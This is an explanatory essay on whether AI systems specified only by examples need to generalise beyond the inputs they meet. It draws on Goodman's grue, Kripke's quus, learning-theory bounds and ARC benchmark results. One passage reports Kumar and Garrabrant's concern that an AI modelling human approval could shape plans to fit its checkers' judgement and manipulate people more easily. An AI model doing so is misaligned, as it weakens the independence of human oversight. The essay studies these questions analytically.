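# Does a system specified only by examples need to generalise correctly beyond the inputs it will meet?

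## What are the grue objection and the bounded-deployment reply?

Example-only specification means giving a system inputs paired with the wanted outputs, with no description of the task in words. The person who gives the examples has an intended rule in mind, a function from inputs to outputs, and hopes the system will also follow it on new inputs. But any finite set of examples fits many rules, and some of these differ from the intended rule on untested inputs. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known illustration, the predicate "grue". The grue objection is that a system specified only by examples may learn such a rule. The bounded-deployment reply is that these rules do no harm if the inputs they get wrong never, or hardly ever, occur in use.

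### A task given by examples

In programming by example, a user supplies a few inputs and outputs, and software searches for a short program that produces those outputs from those inputs. Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, does this for text in spreadsheets. Gulwani and Jain, in *Programming by Examples*, describe a user who wants to pull the year out of each entry in a column. The first entry is "Missing page numbers, 1993", and the user types 1993 beside it. Both "extract the last number" and "extract the first number" fit this example, because the entry contains only one number. On the next entry, "64-67, 1995", "extract the last number" returns 1995, but "extract the first number" returns 64.

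If the user adds 1995 as another example, "extract the first number" no longer fits, but many other rules do. One made-up rule is to extract the last number if the entry is shorter than 200 characters, and otherwise leave the cell blank. A rule is grue-like if it fits every example but departs from the intended rule once some further condition, called its switching condition, holds. Here the switching condition is a length of 200 characters or more.

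A learner can learn the 200-character rule only if that rule is in its hypothesis class, the set of rules it is able to consider. A class whose rules cannot refer to length excludes it. The rules in the class that fit all the examples so far form the "version space". Further examples can remove rules from this set but cannot add any.

Gulwani and Jain call examples "a severe under-specification of the user's intent", and their measurements support this. They used about 300 tasks from real customers to test ways of choosing among the programs that fit the examples. With one example per task, choosing the shortest program gave a correct one in 2.4% of tasks, compared with 14.2% for choosing at random and 69.2% for a ranking method trained on other customers' tasks. So with a single example, preferring short programs was nearly useless, but information about the kinds of thing people ask for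 helped.

The obvious remedy is to tell the system in words that the column should hold years. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* gives a reason to avoid verbal instructions, though it does not propose examples as the substitute. They are wary of designs for artificial general intelligence, AI with broad rather than specialised abilities, that rely on "human models", or learned models of what people value, approve of or think. Suppose such a system designs a mass transit network for a new city and the plans look good to the engineers who check them. If the system has a model of human approval, the plans may look good partly because the system fitted them to the engineers' judgement, so the check is less independent than it seems. If the system knows about transit and little about people, a good-looking plan is better evidence of a good plan. They add that knowledge of human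 psychology makes manipulation easier, and that a bug (their toy example is a flipped sign on the objective) could do more damage in a system that represents human preferences than in one that does not.

A system that follows instructions in ordinary language has to work out what speakers mean, and systems usually learn this from human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI trained in a computer-generated environment is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Input-output pairs for a narrow technical task also seem to contain little information about people, though even abstract puzzles contain some about whoever set them.

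Avoiding human models creates what they call the specification problem. Humans have to turn a useful task into a well-specified one that makes no reference to people, either unaided or using systems that do not model humans. Specifying the task only by examples is one possible solution, and the grue objection is a reason to think that it fails.

### Goodman's riddle

Goodman first posed the problem in a 1946 note, *A Query on Confirmation*. Someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE Day (8 May 1945), and every marble is red. We expect the hundredth, drawn the next day, to be red too. Now say that a marble has the property S if it is red and drawn by VE Day, or some other colour and drawn later. All ninety-nine marbles also have S. On the theories of confirmation that Goodman was criticising, the evidence therefore supports the prediction that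 the hundredth marble will have S, and so will not be red.

The grue objection does not depend on a date. Goodman gives a second version in which the switch applies to a single case: a marble has S if it is red and is not marble number 100, or is not red and is marble number 100.

The emerald example came later, in the 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. An object is grue if someone observes it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald so far observed is both green and grue. If all emeralds are grue, the ones nobody observes before that time are blue, but no stone has to change colour. Many later writers use a simpler definition, in which grue things are green before that time and blue afterwards, and the next step is easiest to follow with that definition.

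The definition of green also mentions a date if it is written in terms of grue and "bleen", a companion word for what is blue before the date and green afterwards. This is Goodman's answer to the objection that grue is a trick because its definition mentions a date, and short accounts of the riddle often leave it out. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) sets the date at January 1, 2030 and describes imaginary speakers who have the words grue and bleen but no words for green or blue. To say that all emeralds are green, they would have to say that all emeralds are grue until 2030 and bleen from then on. The translation is exact, because the green things are the grue ones before the date and the bleen ones after it. To these speakers, green is the contrived predicate. Goodman had already made this point in his 1946 note, where he held that a system whose basic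 predicate is S is quite as admissible as one whose basic predicate is "red".

Whether a predicate's definition mentions a date and how long the definition is both depend on the words one starts with, so neither can show which predicate is the sound one. Appeals to simplicity have the same problem. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that one can always define a new symbol, Ξ, so that an entire theory reads Ξ = 0, which makes all theories equally simple. His own solution is to ask which quantities we can measure directly, but he reports that after seventy years no solution is widely accepted.

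Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. As *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts it, the only reason to favour green is that the predicate is embedded in our practices of classifying and justifying, and this may be a historical accident. Sober objects in *No Model, No Inference* that a record of which words people have used describes only the past, so it cannot show that one prediction is better supported than another. He argues that the preference for green rests on empirical assumptions, for instance that emeralds share a microstructure and that microstructure determines colour.

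Goodman was writing about scientific inference, but his riddle applies with little change to a machine whose designer supplies a finite list of examples. Any reasonably rich rule language contains the intended rule and also rules that match it on every listed example but differ elsewhere. Since all of these rules fit the examples, the examples cannot be used to choose between them. A preference for the simplest rule does not settle the choice either, because the intended rule would be complicated for a machine whose basic terms resembled grue and bleen. The designer could ask for the rule people would find natural, but the machine would then need information about people, which the designer set out to exclude.

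Designers can partly avoid this problem by writing human categories into the rule language by hand, as Gulwani and Jain do with their small languages of text operations. This builds in a human preference without requiring the machine to model anyone. It excludes the stranger candidate rules, but it doesn't exclude "extract the first number" when the user wants "extract the last number", because both are equally natural.

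### Quus

The reply is easiest to see with a different strange rule, from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke calls the function "quus" and writes it ⊕. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes the definition:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Kripke used the quus function to ask a question about meaning. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen describes a person who has only ever computed with numbers below 57 and who now answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic asks what fact makes it true that this person used to mean addition by "plus" and not quus, in which case the answer should be 5. All the person's past sums fit both functions. The sceptic's doubt is about what fixes the meaning of a word, whereas Goodman's riddle is about which predictions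 the evidence supports. The bounded-deployment reply uses Kripke's function but doesn't need to answer his question.

Suppose an adding machine computes quus, and its owner only uses it on whole numbers from 0 to 56. The machine gives the right sum for all 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of these numbers, so the owner loses nothing by having bought a machine that computes quus instead of addition.

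Kripke also describes a more extreme function, "skaddition", which agrees with addition on all numbers small enough for us to have any disposition to add them in our lifetimes, and gives 5 for the rest. Kripke's sceptic treats this as a further difficulty, because even a lifetime of correct sums leaves open which function a person meant. But the owner of a skaddition machine would get the right answer to every sum they ever gave it, and would have little reason to want more.

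### The reply as an argument

Call the inputs that users in fact give a system its deployment inputs, and the probabilities with which different inputs turn up in use its deployment distribution. The reply then runs:

1. An example-only specification succeeds if the system gives the wanted output on its deployment inputs.
2. A grue-like rule agrees with the intended rule on every input that does not meet its switching condition.
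3. Within some range of inputs, the examples have eliminated every rule in the rule language whose switching condition any input meets.
4. The deployment inputs stay within that range. (This is the premise most in dispute.)
5. So the system gives the wanted output on its deployment inputs, whichever surviving rule it computes, and the specification succeeds.

Most real systems would need a looser version, which replaces "all" with "nearly all" where appropriate and uses the deployment distribution instead of a range with hard limits.

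The argument has no canonical statement, and its premises come from separate literatures. Premise 1 uses roughly the same standard of success as Gulwani and Jain's tests, where a program is correct if it gives the right output on all the other inputs in the same task, whatever it would do with quite different text. Elsewhere they set a stricter standard, saying that such programs should work "with perfect precision on any new valid input". A user who saves the year-extracting program for next year's file will want something closer to that.

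Premise 2 is true by definition and follows directly from Goodman's and Kripke's constructions. Premise 3 is a claim about how much the examples have ruled out, and it can easily be false. After one example, "extract the first number" was still a candidate, and it failed on the very next row. Computational learning theory studies when claims of this kind hold, at least in a looser, probabilistic form. In Gulwani and Jain's tests, even the random choice was correct 86.6% of the time after four examples.

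The remaining premise is that deployment inputs stay within bounds. Classical learning theory assumes a version of it. According to *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), the theory of the 1980s explains how a learner that has seen enough data from one distribution can account for more data from it. The paper treats grue as an early form of a different problem, in which the later data come from a different distribution. Success then depends on which hypotheses the learner favours by default, even when the data, the hypothesis class and both distributions are fixed. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the examples and that of the deployment inputs, and a novel input is a deployment input of a kind that the examples did not cover. When either occurs, the conclusion can be false even if the first three premises are true.

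Ordinary use can easily take a system outside the bound. Suppose a shopkeeper uses the quus machine to add up a bill of 30, 20, 10 and 5, where every price is under 57. The machine gives 50, then 60, then 5 for 60 + 5, because its own output has become an input. If the switching condition is a date, the system will reach it whatever anyone types. Kumar and Garrabrant's transit planners try their system on invented cities before the real one, so the trials leave out the input they care about most. A system might abstain on such inputs and hand the case back to a person, but it would first have to recognise them.

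The reply avoids Goodman's riddle rather than solving it. It gives no reason to expect the unobserved emeralds to be green, but on this view the task doesn't require one, because a jeweller who will only handle stones that somebody observed before the deadline doesn't need to know the colour of the rest. The designer still has to predict which inputs the system will meet, and Sober's lesson that past observations favour no prediction without further assumptions applies there too. "Every number so far has been below 57" fits both "every number will be" and "every number will be until Tuesday". But the designer now has to choose between those two, and the designer knows the shop and already thinks in terms of green rather than grue. With the column of years there may be nothing to predict, because all the rows are in the spreadsheet before the program runs.

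## Which grue-like rules does the reply make harmless?

The bounded-deployment reply works for the quus machine because its owner never gives it a number above 56. It is much less effective against some other grue-like rules, and almost useless against grue itself. How well it works against a rule depends on how much agreement the user needs and on when the inputs meet the rule's switching condition.

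### How much agreement is enough?

Write f for the intended rule, h for the rule the system has learned and D for the deployment distribution. The strict version of the reply requires

h(x) = f(x) for every deployment input x

and the statistical version requires only

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D

where ε is an error rate the user is prepared to accept. The two come apart quickly with heavy use. If a system errs on 1% of inputs and the inputs are independent, it gets through 300 of them without a mistake only about 5% of the time. That may be fine for someone tidying a spreadsheet, but not if a single mistake can do serious damage. The statistical version also allows all the mistakes to fall on the inputs that matter most, because ε only limits how often they happen.

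Results on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, show how large the gap can be. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Apart from a general instruction to find the rule, the task is specified only by examples. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles of this type for *ConceptARC at Scale*, each with three example pairs and ten test grids. The best open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23.2%. Some of these failures may be mistakes in applying the right rule, so the figures don't measure how often the model inferred a wrong one.

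More examples helped by both standards. A small network trained from scratch on the puzzles solved 17.6% of the grids and 2% of the whole puzzles when it had three examples of each puzzle. With 24 examples, it solved 77.4% of the grids and 58.3% of the whole puzzles.

### When do inputs meet the switching condition?

In *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, Thorn and Schurz (2024) discuss a device, taken from Johannesson, that accepts any whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and returns 0 or 1. Suppose its designer wants it to return 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, and supplies 1,000 randomly chosen examples.

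Some switching conditions never arise in use. A rule might swap its answers for numbers above 1,000,000, but the device doesn't accept such numbers, so this rule passes even the strict test.

Other grue-like rules go wrong only on inputs that rarely arise. For example, a rule might swap its answers on the top thousand inputs, from 999,001 to 1,000,000. If all inputs are equally likely, each use has about a 0.1% chance of going wrong. The rule satisfies the statistical version with ε at 1%, but fails the strict version as soon as somebody enters one of those numbers. A random sample of 1,000 examples misses the top thousand about 37% of the time, so if the rule language contains rules like this, the designer should expect some of them to fit all the examples.

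An input can also meet a rule's condition just by being new. Johannesson's own example is a rule that agrees with the intended one on the 1,000 sampled numbers and disagrees on all the others, so it gives the wrong answer on 999,001 of the 1,000,001 possible inputs. Narrowing the inputs doesn't help unless the user keeps to those whose answers the designer has already supplied. A rule that changes on a date just after the last example has the same effect, because every later use falls after that date.

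The same rule can be harmless to one user and useless to another. A rule that switches in 2100 doesn't matter to an owner who will scrap the system in 2040.

### Goodman's own example

In Goodman's riddle, the switch comes while people are still looking at new emeralds. Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, states explicitly that the switching time is in the future but not too far off, so we expect to be around when it arrives, with very many emeralds still unobserved.

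Suppose a designer collects examples of emeralds until June and uses the system from September to predict the colours of newly mined stones. If the switching time t is in 2100, a system that has learned grue will probably never make a mistake because of it. If t is the following March, the system will be right for six months and then wrong about every new stone. If t is in July, after the last example but before the first use, it will be wrong about every new stone from the first day, so the statistical version of the reply fails along with the strict one.

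Scorzato notes that the data support "green" and "grue" equally well for any switching time still in the future. So if there is any gap between the last example and the first use, some version of grue switches during it, and the designer can't dismiss July as an odd date. In terms of the earlier argument, either the examples have not eliminated every rule that switches within the permitted range, or the range ends in June and all the deployment inputs lie outside it.

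Thorn and Schurz ran simulations in which the switching condition was not being in the sample. They drew random samples of 100 objects from a domain of 10,000. For an ordinary property such as being green, the proportion in the sample differed from the proportion in the whole domain by less than 0.04 on average, however common the property was. They also tested a version of grue that applies to green objects in the sample and to non-green objects outside it. When every object was green, the gap was 0.99, because all 100 sampled objects had this property and none of the other 9,900 did. Thorn and Schurz explain that drawing a sample does not normally change which objects are green, but does change which are grue. This gives a person good reason to distrust predictions made with grue, but it doesn't prevent a system from learning grue if its rule language contains it.

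### Can the designer hide the date?

One response is to keep the date from the system. If the learned rule is a fixed function of its input, and the input contains no date, the rule must treat identical emeralds the same way in June and September. Rules that mention t are then outside the rule language, so the designer has excluded them without relying on simplicity or entrenchment. This seems to rule out date-dependent rules for an adding machine that receives only two numbers.

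Richer inputs tend to contain clues to the date. The bibliographic entries in the earlier spreadsheet example include years, so a rule could extract the last number if it is below 2000 and otherwise leave the cell blank. Every example from the 1990s fits this rule, but the rule would fail on a file from the next decade, even though the system has no clock. Invoice numbers, prices and software versions could also indicate the date.

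Hiding the date resembles an older proposal, made by Carnap and defended by Swinburne, to restrict induction to "qualitative" predicates, which one can apply without knowing how a thing is related to any particular time, place, object or event. Thorn and Schurz object that this excludes too much and too little. For example, it excludes "born in France", even though one can reasonably estimate from a random sample how many members of a group were born in France. Similarly, a system that can't see dates can't learn a tax rule that changes in April.

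Hiding the date excludes too few rules because ordinary physical properties can also identify the sample. If no two emeralds have exactly the same mass, a rule can list the masses of the sampled stones and predict green for those masses and blue for all others. With Johannesson's device, the number someone types in already determines whether it was one of the examples. A designer could exclude such rules by limiting their length, but that is a separate measure from hiding the date.

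The date can also affect a system's inputs through a measuring instrument. Thorn and Schurz imagine an agent called Tamara, who doesn't know the date and whose only colour sensor detects whether things are grue. Suppose a system gets its readings from such a sensor, and its examples pair the reading "grue" with the output "green". The rule it learns ("if the reading is grue, answer green") doesn't include the date, but it goes wrong at t, because from then on the sensor reports newly examined green stones as not grue. Tamara doesn't work out that her emeralds are green until she learns the date, so in her case hiding the date makes things worse.

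To rule this out, the designer has to know that the sensor tracks green and not grue, which the examples can't establish. Thorn and Schurz think common sense and science can establish it. On their view, whether a stone is green depends only on the stone itself, and anyone who disagrees is making a factual mistake. A designer who built the sensor can probably rely on this. So hiding the date works best when the inputs are short and come from instruments that the designer understands.

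### What does the user give up?

Even when the reply succeeds, the user may have the right outputs without the right rule. The same gap appears in statistical learning theory, which looks for rules with low "risk", meaning low expected loss on inputs from a fixed distribution. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in *Reliable Reasoning*, a review of Harman and Kulkarni's book of that name, stress that minimising risk is not the same as finding true rules. The two aims can conflict. They quote Vladimir Vapnik, one of the theory's founders, as saying that someone fitting a polynomial to a small number of observations often has to choose a lower degree than the true one, even if they know the true degree. The theory can therefore recommend a rule that its user knows to be false.

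Kelly and Mayo-Wilson don't count this against a theory of prediction, but they point out a practical drawback. A learner could find an accurate rule for predicting lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. If the government made everyone wash their clothes, the rule would predict much less cancer, and it would be wrong. The policy changes the distribution for which the rule had low risk. They argue that predicting a policy's effects requires a theory of what causes what.

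*Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* (Strevens 2009) distinguishes the Best Rule from the True Rule. In the theory's standard setting, the truth is a set of probabilities, such as the probability that an animal with a certain appearance is a dog. The Best Rule is the yes-or-no rule that makes the fewest errors. If 70% of the animals with some appearance are dogs, the Best Rule calls all of them dogs. Strevens concludes that one may regard such a rule as useful but not true.

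That gap between the two rules comes from chance, and it would disappear if an animal's appearance determined whether it was a dog. Grue-like rules create a different gap, which remains even when chance plays no part. For an owner who only adds numbers below 57, addition and quus both have zero risk, so both are Best Rules, and no amount of data from the owner's sums can distinguish between them.

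Strevens also considers a method that predicts each new case from the most similar past ones. A science built on this method would have an enormous, growing data bank at its centre instead of laws. He means this as a worry about treating learning theory as an account of science, but someone who accepts the bounded-deployment reply need not mind. A table of the 3,249 sums would serve the quus machine's owner as well as a machine that adds. However, the owner couldn't use the table to find out what 57 + 1 is, and its perfect record wouldn't be evidence that it could cope with larger numbers, so the owner would need new evidence each time the use widened.

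### Right answers from unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how often AI models get right answers from rules that nobody intended. It uses ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each attempted 480 test grids, 30 for each concept, and had to give the output grid and state the rule in words.

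The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand into three groups: rules that captured the intended abstraction, rules that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and rules that did not fit the examples. When four annotators independently sorted a subset, pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. In the results below, the models received the puzzles as grids of numbers and could run Python code, while the human participants, from an earlier study, saw images.

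| | Output grids correct | Correct outputs with an unintended rule that fits the examples | Correct outputs with a rule that does not fit the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Humans | 73% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini were based on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain, because about 19% of the human rules for correct outputs were missing or too unclear to classify. Only the unintended rules that fit the examples can be grue-like.

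One of Claude's rules is close to an ideal case for the reply. The task was to identify the bottom shape in an overlapping stack. Claude picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. This rule fits the examples and would also give the right answer on the puzzle's other test grids, but Beger and colleagues point out that it would fail on very similar puzzles where the bottom shape is not the sparsest. In another puzzle, the task was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size and then by the number standing for their colour, and removed the first two. That rule also fitted every example, but it failed on the test grid.

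The published percentages allow a rough count of how often such rules came with a correct output. Across the three models, about 312 of the stated rules fitted all the examples in an unintended way, and roughly half of these (158) came with a correct output on the next input. For rules that captured the intended abstraction, the figure was 686 out of about 772, or 89%. Harder puzzles probably produce both more unintended rules and more mistakes, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. The models may also not have used the rules they stated, although the stated rule matched the output grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

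Some of the unintended rules may do no harm on any input. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule checked whether a cell touched an empty region that reached the edge of the grid, which is close to a definition of being outside. Beger and colleagues classify rules by the concepts they use and don't regard the unintended ones as incorrect, whereas the reply is only about outputs.

In a preliminary test, the same team replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "!" and "&". On ARC's public evaluation puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with the digits, but 63.2% and 67.1% with the symbols. They suspect that the model was fitted too closely to the digits. If so, the switching condition was a change of notation, which would never have occurred while everyone used the standard format.

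A follow-up paper, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested five newer models on 400 ARC puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to an input. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five extra tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the share it solved. Part of that gap is inevitable, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. But GPT-5.4 was also unreliable when retested. On 15 of 20 puzzles where it had passed everything, it failed at least one of ten further rounds with new test material.

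Its written programs did much better. The researchers ran the programs for those 20 puzzles on up to 10,000 more inputs of the same type, and none went from passing to failing. On a much broader range of inputs, the accuracy of the models' programs fell to roughly 3%. In one puzzle, every example grid is three cells wide, and the position of a grey cell in each row determines the row's new colour. The broader version allows wider grids and divides each row into three regions. A program that handles only three columns is right on every grid of the original kind but fails on wider ones, which the examples gave a solver little reason to expect.

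## How many examples are needed, and where must they come from?

An example eliminates a rule only if the rule gets that example wrong. So a rule that errs on many of the inputs a user will give is unlikely to get every example right in a long list, provided the examples are like those inputs. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant developed this idea into a theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, in which the learned rule is very likely to be right on nearly all inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), Gilbert Harman introduced the idea to philosophers in his Nicod lectures, and he and Sanjeev Kulkarni developed it in their book *Reliable Reasoning*.

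### A bound for a finite rule language

Suppose the rule language H contains |H| rules. The designer draws m examples independently from the deployment distribution and labels each correctly. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution, and surviving if it fits all the examples.

1. A bad rule gives the right answer on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
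2. Because the draws are independent, it gives the right answer on all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H|e^(−εm).

Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the designer will accept, and solving for m gives

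m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every surviving rule is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs, so the designer doesn't need to know which one the system has learned.

A language with 40 bits for each rule can have 2^40 rules, or about 1.1 trillion. The natural logarithm of 2^40 is 27.7, and 99% confidence adds 4.6, for a total of 32.3. For an error rate of 1%, the designer needs 32.3 / 0.01, or about 3,230 examples. For an error rate of 0.01%, the designer needs about 323,000.

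The size of the language matters much less than the error rate. Squaring the number of rules, from 2^40 to 2^80, raises the first figure only from 3,230 to about 6,000. Adding a separate version of grue for every second of the next century, about 3.2 billion rules in all, would raise the requirement by less than one example. The bound doesn't depend on how simple or entrenched a rule is, so it applies equally to grue and green.

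All of this depends on where the examples come from. If the system will meet emeralds from the whole century, the examples must span the century too. Three million emeralds from this June would not rule out any version of grue that switches from green to blue after June.

The bound is also useless for the handful of examples that people usually give. With three examples, 2^40 rules and an ε of 1%, the bound on the probability of a bad survivor is about a trillion, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Even guaranteeing with 99% confidence that the survivors err on at most half the inputs takes 47 examples, using the slightly sharper (1 − ε)^m. A tiny rule language doesn't help much, because a single rule that errs on 10% of inputs will still fit three random examples 73% of the time.

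Yet in Gulwani and Jain's tests, four examples were usually enough for even a randomly picked program to be correct. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound has to allow for rules that err only slightly more than ε of the time. In a small language of text operations, most wrong programs probably fail on most rows, so one or two examples are enough to rule them out. But the evidence for this comes from particular tasks, so someone with a different kind of task would have to measure again.

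Sometimes no rule in the language fits every example, perhaps because the intended rule is missing or somebody mislabelled an example. In that case, according to Zhao's *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction* (2018), the chance that any rule's error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by ε or more is at most 2|H|e^(−2ε²m). Because ε now appears squared, the same language, error margin and confidence require about 165,000 examples instead of 3,230.

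### Infinitely many rules

Both bounds fail if the rule language is infinite, as it is if grue can switch at any instant. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced |H| with the VC dimension. A set of rules "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling the inputs yes or no, some rule produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules shatter, or infinity if there is no largest.

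Harman and Kulkarni summarise the main result in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009), a symposium on their book. Suppose a learner always picks the rule with the fewest errors on the examples. If and only if the VC dimension is finite, one can calculate how many examples will very probably bring that rule close to the best rule in the language, whatever the distribution.

Goodman's predicates have a low VC dimension. Let each input be the date on which someone first examines an emerald, and let the rule language contain "always green" and, for every t, "green before t, blue from then on". These rules can label any single date green or blue, but none labels an earlier date blue and a later one green. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even though the language is infinite.

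Johannesson's kind of rule agrees with the intended rule on a particular sample and reverses it everywhere else. Suppose the language includes such a rule for every finite sample from an infinite range of inputs. Then for any labelling of a finite set of inputs, the language includes a rule that produces it, because the rule's sample can be exactly those inputs on which the labelling agrees with the intended rule. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and however many examples the designer supplies, some rule will fit them all and be wrong about nearly everything else.

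The general VC bounds ask for far more examples than simple cases need. Applied to the emerald language, the version that Zhao quotes requires about 1.7 million examples for a 1% error margin at 99% confidence. A direct argument gets by with 459. Suppose the intended rule is "always green", and let t* be the date after which the last 1% of the deployment inputs fall. Every bad rule switches before t*, so it gets all the inputs after t* wrong, and one example from that final stretch removes all the bad rules at once. The chance that m random examples include none from that stretch is 0.99^m, which drops below 1% at m = 459. (Part of the difference is that the general bound also covers cases where no rule fits perfectly.)

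Zhao complains that the VC dimension can be hard to find. She proves that no general procedure can decide whether a set of rules definable by a formula of arithmetic has finite VC dimension. She grants that one can usually tell for a particular set, which is what a designer needs.

### Which rules go into the language?

Goodman called a predicate "projectible" if its past instances support predictions about new ones. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson report that Harman and Kulkarni interpret projectibility in two ways, one for each learning method they discuss.

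The simpler method starts with a limited set of rules and chooses the one that makes the fewest errors on the examples. On this reading, the unprojectible rules are the ones left out of the set. Harman and Kulkarni stress that the method makes sense only if the set is significantly limited, since otherwise it allows every possible inference about new cases.

The other method, structural risk minimisation, keeps all the rules but arranges them in a series of nested sets with increasing VC dimension. It then balances a rule's fit to the examples against how late in the series the rule first appears. Projectibility depends on this position, so a learner could still adopt grue if the evidence were good enough to make up for its late place. With a suitable series, the chosen rule's error rate approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples grows. But there may be no way to calculate in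 advance how many examples that will take.

Neither reading explains why green should come before grue, and neither does the VC dimension. Reversing all the answers after t in any set of yes-or-no rules doesn't change which inputs the set shatters, so a language based on green and blue has the same VC dimension as its counterpart based on grue and bleen. Harman and Kulkarni say that the choice of features and rules is "much more an art than a science". Someone who accepts the bounded-deployment reply can accept this too, provided that the examples come from the deployment distribution. Then a badly chosen language may need more examples, or contain no rule that fits, but the errors will show up in the sample.

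### Do examples and inputs share a distribution?

Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, calls it "a very special assumption" that the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. A slightly weaker assumption is that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. He doubts that many applications satisfy either assumption.

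In 1703 Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz about comparing the lifespans of young and old people. If the young person outlived the old one in 1,000 pairs and the reverse happened in 500, Bernoulli thought he could safely conclude that the first outcome was twice as likely. Leibniz doubted this, replying that new diseases appear and that things may still vary in future, however many deaths have been observed.

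Shafer thinks that modern data have the same problem. The data sets that researchers use to compare learning methods generally fail tests of exchangeability, so researchers shuffle them first as standard practice. This makes the training and test cases random samples of the same collection, so the measured error rate is a fair estimate for the rest of that collection, but it may be a poor one for data that arrive next year. A researcher who shuffled emeralds from before and after t would find that grue predicted badly, but a user who had only the earlier emeralds would not.

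Shafer adds that the VC guarantees require "such cosmic sample sizes" that they do little to explain why the methods work. Part of his explanation is that successful methods rely less on a stable supply of inputs than on a stable relation between inputs and answers. But a stable relation can't be enough for every learner. If emeralds are always green, the relation between emeralds and their colour never changes, yet a system that has learned grue still fails at t.

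Harman and Kulkarni reply that some real tasks come close to the assumption, such as reading handwritten zip codes for the post office. They also say that the basic theory works well enough if conditions change slowly. This seems right for gradual changes in handwriting, but it helps less with a grue-like rule. Even if the mix of inputs changes very little from one day to the next, such a rule can go from making no errors to making only errors once the date reaches t. Other bounds cover distributions that differ, but they require some measure of how far apart the distributions are.

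Shafer describes "on-line" prediction, in which the learner finds out the right answer after each case and can adjust before the next. Good prediction in this setting doesn't depend on a fixed distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple version without probabilities, which assumes that either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some t. A learner that predicts green until a blue emerald turns up, and then adopts the matching version of grue, makes at most one mistake. A learner that always predicts blue for the next emerald never settles on "all emeralds are green", even if it is true. The entry notes that the result depends on which sequences of observations are possible, and that the same analysis favours grue under some other assumptions.

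A spreadsheet user who checks and corrects every row is in roughly this on-line position. Someone who supplies examples and then leaves the system to run lacks this protection, because nobody corrects the system when it starts making mistakes.

### New places and times

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, distinguish two inferences in the use of a trained model. The model generalises from its training examples to new cases, and a person infers that the cases it will be used on are sufficiently like the data used to train and test it. A low error rate on test data is a guide to performance in use only if the person's inference is correct.

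They are especially concerned with places and times that nobody can sample. Researchers have used priors learned from ordinary or synthetic pictures to reconstruct images of distant objects from sparse and noisy radio telescope data. Others apply machine learning to past climates, which are known from traces in ice cores, tree rings, corals and lake sediments. Nobody can photograph the distant object up close to check the picture, so a designer can't label a random subset of the real targets.

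Spelda and Stritecky argue that statistical learning theory can't justify the person's inference without circular reasoning. Its theorems assume that the old and new data share a distribution, or at least that some relation holds in both, which is what the person needs to establish. They conclude that nobody can show such a use to be reliable, and that at best one can show it is optimal given the record so far.

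Their account of optimality comes from Gerhard Schurz, whose work with Thorn on grue also bears on this subject. Schurz's method combines the predictions of several competing methods in a weighted average, with weights that grow exponentially with each method's past success. With k methods and n rounds of prediction, its success rate falls short of the best method's by at most

1.78 × √(ln k / n)

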